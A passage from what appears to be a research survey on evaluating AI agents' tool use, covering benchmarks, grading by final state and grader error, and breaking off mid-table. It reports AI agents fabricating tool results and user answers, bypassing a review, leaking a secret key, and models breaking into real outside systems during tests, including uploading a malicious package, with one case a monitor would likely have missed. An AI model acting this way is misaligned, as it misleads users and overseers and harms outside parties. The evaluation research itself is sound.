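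Evaluators often design scenarios to bring out failures, and the resulting failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 behaviours in conversations that put the model under pressure over several turns. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers with the stated aim of finding substantial misalignment. Such tests can still show that a model is capable of a certain kind of misconduct.

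The main difficulty in real sessions is labelling. Severe cases are rare, so even an accurate judge can produce many false alarms. If 1% of sessions contained severe misconduct and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about half of the flagged sessions would contain no severe misconduct. Transluce therefore had a second model challenge the severe verdicts. Records can also lack the context a judge needs. Zhang found users who kept giving an agent work after it had bypassed a review, which may mean they didn't mind skipping the review. A model's own reasoning can also mislead a judge. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions seem justified.

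Reports of individual incidents are more certain, but they don't give a rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which had elements of both overreach and deception.

AISI's replay combined the two approaches by starting from a real incident and then varying the information available to the model. This made the cause of the behaviour easier to study, but realism became a problem again. The researchers had to exclude GPT-6 Astra from the results because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation.

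## Using tools correctly

Using a tool takes five steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. The last step is reporting the tool's results faithfully. In one coding session that Transluce examined, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken, so the agent made up the user's answers.

### Five steps in one request

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has just added a company to a stock watchlist and now wants to buy 150 of its shares at the current market price. The assistant has separate tools for looking up a stock and for placing an order.

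| Step | What the assistant should do | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | Recognise that it has to look up today's price | It relies on a price it remembers |
| Choosing the tool | Use the stock look-up, then the order tool | It looks up the user's past orders instead |
| Filling in the arguments | Enter "Buy", the right company, $457.23 and 150 shares | It enters "Sell", or 1,500 shares |
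| Ordering the calls | Get the price before placing the order | It places the order first, at a guessed price |
| Reporting the results | Tell the user what the order tool returned | It says the purchase went through when the call had failed |

*PluginEval* (2026) counts missed tools, wrong arguments and needless calls separately to help locate the faulty step. A request still passes only if the model calls every required tool with the right arguments.

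### Why early tests were indirect

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested tool use with two benchmarks. One was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A model that already knows the facts can answer without searching, just as it can do school mathematics without a calculator.

Suppose a model can answer a share m of the questions from memory, and uses the tool successfully on a share t of the rest. Then

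score = m + (1 − m) × t.

A model can score 60% by knowing 60% of the answers and never using the tool successfully, or by knowing 20% and using the tool successfully on half of the rest. Running the same questions without the tool would distinguish these cases by estimating the share of answers the model already knows.

Gorilla, their other test, is more direct. The model receives a request and has to write a call to a suitable machine-learning model, which the evaluators compare with a reference call. According to Steel.dev's *Tool use benchmark*, the test targets a common fault of the time, in which models invented functions or arguments. It tests whether the model chooses the right tool and arguments, but not whether it can tell when a tool is unnecessary, put several calls in order or report the results.

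### Comparing a call with a reference

The Gorilla project grew into the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), now the standard test of tool calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the test can cover thousands of functions because it does not have to run them. A program parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name, the argument names and their values. The program then compares each part with a reference.

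Llama Stack, a toolkit from Meta, contains a copy of the checker. For a single call in Python, its main rules are:

- The function's name must match.
- Every required argument must be present, and the call may not contain arguments that are missing from the function's description or the reference.
- Each value must have the right type and be one of the values that the reference accepts. For text, the checker ignores capital letters, spaces and common punctuation, so "April 1, 2024" matches "april 1 2024".
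- The model may leave out an optional argument only if the reference allows it.

When a request needs several independent calls, the model has to make the right number and get every one right, but it can make them in any order.

In a task reproduced on Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, a user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The table applies the rules above to two possible answers and to a shortened version of a book search that Agarwal and colleagues report.

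| Reference | Model's call | Verdict | Is the call right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)` | Pass | Yes |
| `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` | `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.17)` | Fail | No, it assumes a fair die |
| `search_books(keywords=["mystery", "haunted house"])` | `search_books(keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"])` | Fail | Yes |

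The first call passes because the checker matches arguments by name. The book search fails because the checker compares lists item by item, although keyword order doesn't affect the search. The checker also rejects a call that leaves out a page number of 0, even though the function's description gives 0 as the default.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker, which ignores the order of simple lists, accepts the omission of a documented default and allows text with a similar meaning. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, it raised GPT-5.3-chat's accuracy only from 84.1% to 86.7%. The difference was far larger on four other collections of tasks, which the original checker was not designed for. A tolerant checker can also accept wrong answers, because the order of a list matters if it contains the stops on a delivery route, and two similar phrases can name different bank accounts. Strict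 rules do give the same result every time, which is why *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks.

Models often seem to get the arguments of a call wrong. *ToolRM* (2025) assembled 1,500 wrong calls and found that most contained subtle mistakes, such as a wrong value, a missing optional argument or the wrong number of calls. In one call, the model entered five players where the user had six. Forcing a model to write calls in a valid format does not prevent such mistakes. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) imposed the format on Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls, their accuracy on BFCL did not change.

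### From single calls to sequences

Later versions of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, then multi-turn tasks, and finally web search and memory. According to the tracking site LLM Reference, web search and memory now make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, single-turn calls 20%, and tasks in which the model should not call any function 10%. The highest overall score on the site in late October 2026 was 77.5, but such trackers often miss recent models.

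Matching calls against a reference works less well for sequences of calls, because different calls can lead to the same result. For multi-turn tasks, BFCL therefore runs the calls in a simulated system and checks the system's state at the end of each turn, so an agent can recover from a failed call without losing credit. The table shows the accuracy of four models in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, which used 100 to 150 tasks of each kind.

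| Model | Single-turn, curated | Single-turn, contributed functions | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 96.0% | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.0% | 73.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-chat are level on curated single calls but 15 points apart on multi-turn tasks. The curated calls no longer distinguish between good models, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) likewise notes that a model can get a nearly perfect score on them and still fail the multi-turn tasks.

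Even the multi-turn figures overstate how well models handle whole conversations. Agarwal and colleagues split each conversation into separate turns and started each turn from a correct history, so a mistake in one turn could not affect the next. If a model gets each turn right 77.3% of the time, and the turns are independent, it will get four in a row right only about 36% of the time. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays a sequence of tool calls one at a time, records the first call that fails and checks whether the agent still completes the task.

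### Deciding not to call

A model should not call a tool when none of the available tools fits the request, when the user has left out something the tool needs, or when the model can do the job itself.

BFCL tests the first situation by offering a tool that looks relevant but isn't. When asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called a tool that searches for lawsuits. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compared three models trained on different data and found that they made 6, 11 and 17 such calls in 240 tasks.

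The checker is lenient on tasks where the model should not make a call. In the Llama Stack copy, a model passes if the checker finds no readable call in its answer, so a garbled call counts as a decision not to call. A model that can't write a valid call would get full marks, so scores on these tasks mean little unless the same model also does well when it should make a call.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can choose correctly between calling a tool, asking the user a question, saying that the tools can't provide the answer, and answering directly. For example, if a user asks for a student's grades and the only tool returns names and identity numbers, the model should say that it can't get the grades. It might instead invent them or call a grades tool that doesn't exist.

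The When2Tool benchmark, introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), covers the third. It has 18 environments in which the researchers vary the difficulty until a tool becomes necessary, for example by making a calculation larger. They found that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly, which wastes time and money. In simple terms, a call is worth making if

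p₁ − p₀ > c,

where p₁ is the chance of success with the tool, p₀ is the chance without it and c is the cost of the call on the same scale. Because p₀ differs between models, a call that a small model needs may be wasteful for a larger one. A benchmark that labels each task as needing a tool or not can therefore go out of date as models improve.

Checks of the final state usually miss this kind of waste. In Agarwal and colleagues' multi-turn tests, seven of the eight models continued every turn until the harness stopped them at 21 steps. Such uniform behaviour suggests that the set-up was partly responsible. The extra steps made the tasks expensive but didn't lower the score as long as the final state was right.

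### Large and changing collections of tools

Most of these tests show the model a short list of tools. In 2023 the ToolLLM project's benchmark, ToolBench, expanded the choice to more than 16,000 real web interfaces. Descriptions of that many tools do not fit in a prompt, so the agent needs a way to search for the right one. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, AnyTool, which narrows the candidates in stages before the model makes a call. If the search misses the right tool, the model can't choose it, so a low score may reflect the quality of the search more than that of the model.

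ToolBench also relied on live services, which changed or went offline. An unchanged model's score could therefore fall, and scores from different months were hard to compare. StableToolBench, released in 2024, replaced the live services with stored responses and used a language model to simulate any that were missing. This made results more repeatable but the test less realistic, since a simulated service may return something the real one would not.

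Newer benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a set of tools in a common format, so any compatible agent can use them without special code. LiveMCPBench asks agents to find and combine tools from a large collection of these servers, and an LLM judge decides whether they completed the task. MCP-Atlas uses requests that do not name the tools, and its grader checks the final answer for a list of expected facts.

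Both designs accept different routes to the same result, which comparison with a reference call would not allow. They also depend more on how the grader reads free text, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes both in an audit that compares graders' verdicts with human ones. Real servers also bring back some of ToolBench's instability, because their data can change after the evaluators record the expected answer.

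### Results that no tool returned

An answer can contain all the expected words even if the agent never ran a tool. Gurram (2026) studied this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same result for the same call, so a program can work out what a correct agent would have seen.

The program checks that the agent ran the right tools, that the arguments were right, that any changes left the system in the right state, and that the right results support the values in the answer. An attempt is correct only if it passes all four checks.

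Gurram rescored 33,583 attempts by 13 agents, most of them built on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The table compares these checks with a simple word-matching rule on the same attempts. An answer counts as fabricated if it states results or claims a successful change that no tool call produced.

| Model | Word matching | Four checks | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 77.1% | 5.7% |
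| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.2% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.6% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 5.6% | 51.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of these attempts. It still did well on word matching because the benchmark's reference answers only described the tasks. One reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer with an invented temperature still contained the right words.

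In a separate set of runs, agents sometimes reported tool results without running any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.5% of attempts for Hermes 3 8B. These are low estimates, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

The harness was a major cause of the fabrication. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the attempt without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 attempts in which proprietary models ran no tool. Qwen2.5 14B made tool calls in 61% of attempts with this harness and in 93.5% with the model's native format for tool calls. GPT-4o fabricated nothing in 50 attempts under the same rules, so the harness isn't the whole explanation. The fabrication rates therefore describe a model in a particular harness, and they would probably be lower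 if the harness rejected a final answer while a call was pending.

Gurram also measured how a single wrong argument affects the rest of a task. After the model had written its first call, the harness replaced one argument with a plausible but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then received the result for Manchester. The effect is the difference between two error rates on the same tasks:

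effect = P(wrong | argument replaced) − P(wrong | argument unchanged).

Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the error rate rose by 22.0 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs in which the agent ran at least one call and every call was valid, it rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Agents seldom recovered by noticing that something was wrong and repeating the call correctly. Because the harness introduced the mistake, the experiment measures how well agents recover from mistakes, not how often they make them.

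Gemini 2.0 Flash showed an effect of only 0.6 points because it rarely ran a call that the harness could corrupt. A robustness test based only on the size of this effect would reward a model for making up its results. The measured effect also depended on the grader. With a panel of three LLM judges that saw only the task descriptions, the overall effect was 2.5 points.

The absolute scores also depend on the harness, which did not show models the arguments each tool accepts. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

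### Unfamiliar combinations of tools

A model may also do well on a benchmark because the benchmark's tasks keep using the same few combinations of tools. Developers usually write a scenario first and then work out which tool calls it requires. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reversed this order to produce harder and more varied versions of τ²-bench. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

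Their method, TASTE, first samples sequences of tools. The chance of picking tool t after the two previous tools, c, follows the rule

P(t | c) ∝ S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c)^λ,

leaving out a setting that changes during training. S⁺ reflects how often t follows c in sequences that an LLM judge considers plausible, S⁻ does the same for implausible ones, and λ sets the weight of the negative evidence. Changing a reservation straight after cancelling it, for example, becomes unlikely. With this rule, 86.7% of sampled airline sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the researchers picked tools at random.

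TASTE then groups similar sequences and selects one from each group. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each selected sequence, and an agent with partial hints must solve the task to show that it is possible. Finally, another model makes the task harder without changing the required calls. It may make the customer vague or uncooperative, or add a decoy such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

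The new tasks use a much wider range of tool combinations, up to 111% more varied by one measure. The table gives success rates on the original and new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
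| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's scores fell from 82–94% on the original benchmark to 55–61%. The original scores therefore poorly predicted how it would handle harder requests in the same three businesses.

It is less clear that the unfamiliar combinations caused the drop. In the airline and retail tasks, the final hardening step, which added awkward customers and decoys, lowered the success of two agents by 36% to 55% on its own. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop in those areas was 50% to 53% with the same simulated customer, so this step could account for most of it. The sequences did matter somewhat, since agents succeeded 30% less often on the longer half of the new tasks than on the shorter half.

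The size of the drop also depends on which model makes the tasks harder. Keren and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro because GPT-5.2's changes lowered success by only 16% to 37%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same on the original airline tasks but 30 points apart on the new ones. That gap might have been different if another model had made the tasks harder.

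## Acting in external environments

A tool call can be valid and still be a mistake. Suppose the dental clinic's assistant cancels a patient's check-up before looking for another slot. The call names the right patient and appointment, but if next week is full and somebody else takes the old slot, the patient has no appointment. Earlier actions in an environment change what is possible later, so an agent has to plan the order of its actions, notice when one has gone wrong and repair the damage.

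### The interaction loop

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe how an agent and its environment interact. At step t the environment has a state, sₜ, which covers everything that is true of it, such as every entry in the clinic's database. The agent receives an observation, oₜ, such as the result of a tool call or a picture of the screen. It then takes an action, aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probability

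P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The rule is probabilistic because the same action can have different results, for example when a web page fails to load. The loop ends when the agent finishes, when something in the environment crashes or when the agent reaches a fixed step limit.

An environment is partially observable if an observation reveals only some of the state. The clinic's assistant sees the free slots that its tool returned, but not the receptionist who is giving one of them to a caller. It has to choose each action from the history of what it has seen and done:

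hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

Li and colleagues also include rewards in the history, but an agent under test usually gets no score until the attempt is over.

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to search for facts it wasn't given and check them again later, because they may have changed. In an expense claim task from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, the agent has to find the employee's details in an earlier claim, and an email that arrives while it is working changes what it should submit.

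The agent also has to recognise when an observation is misleading. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 as customer-service agents for a simulated computer-parts shop. One customer asked about two graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the shop's database listed the brand as "VortexLabs", so a search by brand found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max told her the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. All three had made valid calls up to that point, so a test of single calls would not have distinguished them.

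Repairing errors matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability ε, and repairs a share ρ of its errors, the chance that it completes n steps with no lasting error is

(1 − ε(1 − ρ))ⁿ,

assuming that errors are independent. With an error rate of 1% and no repairs, the chance is 74% over 30 steps but only 4% over 318. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten would complete 318 steps 73% of the time. These lengths are realistic. Agents took about 30 steps per task in the original OSWorld, and Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 in OSWorld 2.0.

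### From text worlds to working computers

The oldest of these environments are text-based. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent types commands such as "open drawer 2" and sees only what is in front of it, so it has to search the rooms for an object such as a mug. In WebShop, it searches a large catalogue, and buying something ends the attempt, so it can't correct a wrong purchase. Small trained models now do well on both.

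WebArena, from 2023, uses working websites instead of text environments. The sites include a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. Some of the 812 tasks require the agent to find information, while others require it to change something on a site, such as by adding a post. The pages are much more cluttered than WebShop's, and the agent has to navigate between them. Evaluators host the sites themselves and can restore them after each attempt.

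OSWorld, from 2024, tests agents on a whole desktop computer. Many of its 369 tasks involve several programs, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Each task starts from a saved copy of a virtual machine with certain files and windows open, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The agent receives screenshots and acts by moving the mouse, clicking and typing. At the end, a script checks the state of the machine to determine whether the task is complete. The agent therefore needs to plan, recognise what is on the screen and click in the right place.

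Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks such as configuring a network or analysing data. Version 2.0, from late 2025, has 89 tasks. Each task runs in its own container, a small isolated system, and test programs check the result. The agent can easily read the screen, but one careless command can delete files it needs.

In customer service tasks, the agent has to learn part of the environment's state from the customer. τ-bench gives the agent a set of company rules and a database, but the agent has to find out what the simulated customer wants by talking to them. In τ²-bench, the customer has tools as well. An agent trying to restore a customer's mobile connection can't see or change the phone's settings, so it has to talk the customer through checking and changing them.

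The table shows leading scores on some of these benchmarks. The scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, come from a comparison by R&D World (2026).

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Final state of the computer | 85.4% | Claude Mythos Preview, June 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tests run in the container | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
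| OSWorld 2.0 | Final state, every checkpoint | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after June, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do. Scores on the shorter tasks already left little room for improvement, so developers have responded with harder ones. Claude Opus 5 led the newer Terminal-Bench 3.0 in the summer of 2026 with only 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Keren and colleagues also built harder versions of τ²-bench's tasks.

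### Desktop work that takes hours

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, while the median for OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks is about 1.6 hours. OSWorld 2.0 includes 31 websites built for the tasks, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, filled with consistent records for an imaginary user. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

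The grader checks an average of 27 conditions per task and awards partial credit. A task counts as complete only if its final score is 1 (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). The last column below, calculated from the two before it, shows the average credit on tasks that an agent did not complete.

| Model | Cost per task | Tasks completed | Average credit, all tasks | Average credit, incomplete tasks |
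|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $22.30 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

*OSWorld 2.0* describes completing the task as a hard "last mile", but near misses seem to have been uncommon, since Opus 4.8 earned less than half the credit on average for tasks it failed (final column). The average credit of 54.8% also doesn't mean that the model did half the work, because an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worthless to the user even if most of its fields are right.

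Agents completed longer tasks less often, and none of the models in the researchers' comparison completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that the average credit across models was below 30%. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen. A person can easily close it, but the agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

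Agents also tended to carry on with their existing plans when a task changed partway through. In a purchasing task, one chat message overrode an earlier rule, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Only ten tasks change in this way, so the scores are weak evidence of which model copes best, but the recorded attempts show clearly what went wrong.

The researchers also classified what agents did at each point in their attempts, and found that recovering from and repairing errors took up less than 7% of the effort for every model. This is unlikely to be because the agents made few errors, since the models in this analysis completed at most 14% of the tasks. The formula for repairs suggests that over hundreds of steps, even a low error rate ruins most attempts unless the agent catches its mistakes.

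### Grading by final state

Most of these benchmarks grade the environment's final state, as BFCL does for its multi-turn tasks. τ-bench does this by comparing databases. Suppose a passenger asks to move her return flight from 19 to 21 May, on the cheapest flight available, and asks what the change will cost. The airline's rules allow the change, but the agent has to get her confirmation first. The cheapest flight costs $40 more than her old one.

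1. When writing the task, the evaluators record the reference actions. Here there is one, a call that replaces the return flight and charges $40 to the passenger's card.
2. The agent holds its conversation with the simulated passenger and makes its changes in a copy of the airline's database.
3. The grader takes a fresh copy of the starting database and runs the reference action on it. The result is the target database.
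4. The grader compares the agent's database with the target. Any difference is a failure, including a change to another passenger's booking.
5. The grader searches the agent's messages for the facts the passenger needed, in this case "40".

The agent has to pass both checks:

pass = (database matches target) × (required facts stated),

where each factor is 1 or 0. The table shows how this rule would treat five attempts.

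| What the agent does | Database | Required fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up several flights, gets confirmation, makes the change and quotes $40 | Matches | Stated | Pass |
| Makes the right change but quotes $14 | Matches | Missing | Fail |
| Quotes $40 and reports success, although the call failed | Differs | Stated | Fail |
| Cancels the whole booking and makes a new one with the right flights | Differs | Stated | Fail |
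| Makes the right change and quotes $40, but never asks for confirmation | Matches | Stated | Pass |

The last attempt breaks the airline's rules but still passes, because the database doesn't record whether the agent asked for confirmation. Final-state grading can detect a forbidden result, but it misses rules broken on the way to a permitted one. The grader also has to check the trajectory to catch those violations.

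Comparing whole databases works only if the task has a single correct outcome. If the passenger would have been equally happy with 22 May, an agent that chose that date would still fail. Evaluators therefore have to specify the customer's wishes precisely enough to rule out every alternative, although real customers seldom state theirs so precisely.

OSWorld's scripts avoid this problem by checking only the conditions that matter for the task, such as whether a file has the right contents. This allows different solutions, but such a script misses damage it wasn't written to check for. In an audio-mixing task in OSWorld 2.0, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In another task, an agent published a project together with a secret access key. For some tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately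 from the score.

Some results also need judgement, such as whether an edited picture looks right. An LLM judge answers yes-or-no questions about these, and its answers account for about 12% of the score in OSWorld 2.0. Any of these graders can have faults, and an agent can sometimes pass one by taking a shortcut.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also omits the stated goal that all the environments above provide. It consists of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo its last move. It gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, so it has to experiment to work out the rules, infer the goal and then plan how to reach it.

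The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. Half of the private games are for testing frontier models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and use largely different rules, so practising on the public ones should help only a little.

The score measures how efficiently the agent learns. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the level earns

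(h / a)²,

with a cap for agents that are faster than the human baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%.

This scoring makes low figures look worse than they otherwise might. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score 0.4%. A typical person would also score below the human figure of 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them completed it. The baseline for each level is the performance of a fairly efficient person among those who completed it.

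When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*), and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 81.2% for the same model, from ARC Prize's December results, and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

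These later scores are for the standard set-up, in which a model can carry its own notes from one move to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models.

A rise from under 1% to about 80% in eight months is too large to be noise, but its cause is less clear. The foundation believes that models did well on its two earlier benchmarks partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours those puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Developers could likewise train models on invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3's. This would help less with the private games than with the public ones, and a model that learned to explore unfamiliar games this way would still have learned something useful.

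In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system built around an open-weight Qwen model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. Its agents explore by trying a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then save confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files for later use. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Because Frieder designed it for this competition, the score is weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a model without special preparation.

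The ARC-AGI-3 games make some of the same demands as real tasks, but not all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the demands are the same, including novelty, ambiguity and planning. But nothing in a game changes until the agent moves, many mistakes can be undone, and there is no customer to question. A model could therefore master the games and still overlook an email that arrives while it is processing an expense claim.

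### Simulated and live environments

All the benchmarks described here use simulations or private copies of real systems, mainly because, as Li and colleagues explain, practice in the real world is expensive, can hurt people, can expose private data and can't be repeated exactly. OSWorld 2.0 avoids live websites because their layouts change, they block automated visitors, and nobody can reset an account's history between attempts. Live services had similarly made ToolBench's scores drift.

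Simulated environments are less realistic than live ones. A private copy of a travel site doesn't check for automated visitors or change its design without notice, so an agent that does well on the copy may fail on the original. Agents may also learn quirks of the copies, which *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges as a risk. A simulation is also not perfectly repeatable if a language model plays part of it. The original OSWorld 2.0 experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulated user and LLM judge, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen3.7-Plus, the model that also ran its agent. Scores from the two experiments are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both used the same release of the tasks.

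A simulated environment makes a test safe only if the agent can't act outside it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

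The evaluators were partly at fault because they had given the models false information. An agent can't directly observe whether its surroundings are real and has to infer this from clues. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. These cases are weak evidence of how often a correctly informed model would attack a stranger's systems, although the replay of the AISI incident suggests that better information alone might not have prevented the attacks.

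Evaluators should therefore block an agent's access to anything outside the test at the network level, and check that the block works, rather than rely on a statement in the prompt. Private copies of websites don't block this access on their own. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, the machines sent their web traffic out through a proxy, and some agents browsed the open web as well as the 31 copies.

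*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes more unintended actions, this time on real websites. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A developer with such a policy can still run WebArena, τ-bench or ARC-AGI-3, none of which needs access to the outside world, but can't run a test like BrowseComp as designed, because the agent has to find obscure facts on the open web. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent, according to R&D World.

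One replacement for the live web is an archive of web pages with its own search engine. Every model then searches the same material and can't affect anyone outside, but a model may fail because the archive lacks a page it would have found on the live web. Another is a gateway that lets an agent read live pages but blocks forms, uploads and logins. This is more realistic, but the pages still change from month to month, and just opening some links has an effect, such as cancelling a subscription.

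An archive seems better for comparing models, and a gateway for checking whether the archive gives representative results. Scores from either are not directly comparable with scores from the open web. To measure how much of a difference comes from the environment, evaluators would need to run the same model on the same questions in both environments.

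## Whether the grader's verdict is right

A grader can pass a failed attempt, which is a false positive, or fail a successful one, which is a false negative. In the dental clinic example, a grader that relied on the assistant's closing message could produce a false positive. One that accepted only the ten o'clock slot would produce a false negative if the assistant booked an equally suitable slot at eleven.

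The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in a score:

official score − true score = (FP − FN) / N,

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives and N is the number of attempts. A grader that makes many mistakes can therefore give a nearly correct average, while one that makes a few, all in the same direction, gives a biased one. The balance can also differ between models, which distorts comparisons.

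### How often experts disagree with graders

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. The experts read the request, the tool calls and their results, the state changes and the final answer, then decided whether the user got what they asked for. They disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

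| Benchmark | Type of grader | Attempts | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Program checks the database, with further checks on messages | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
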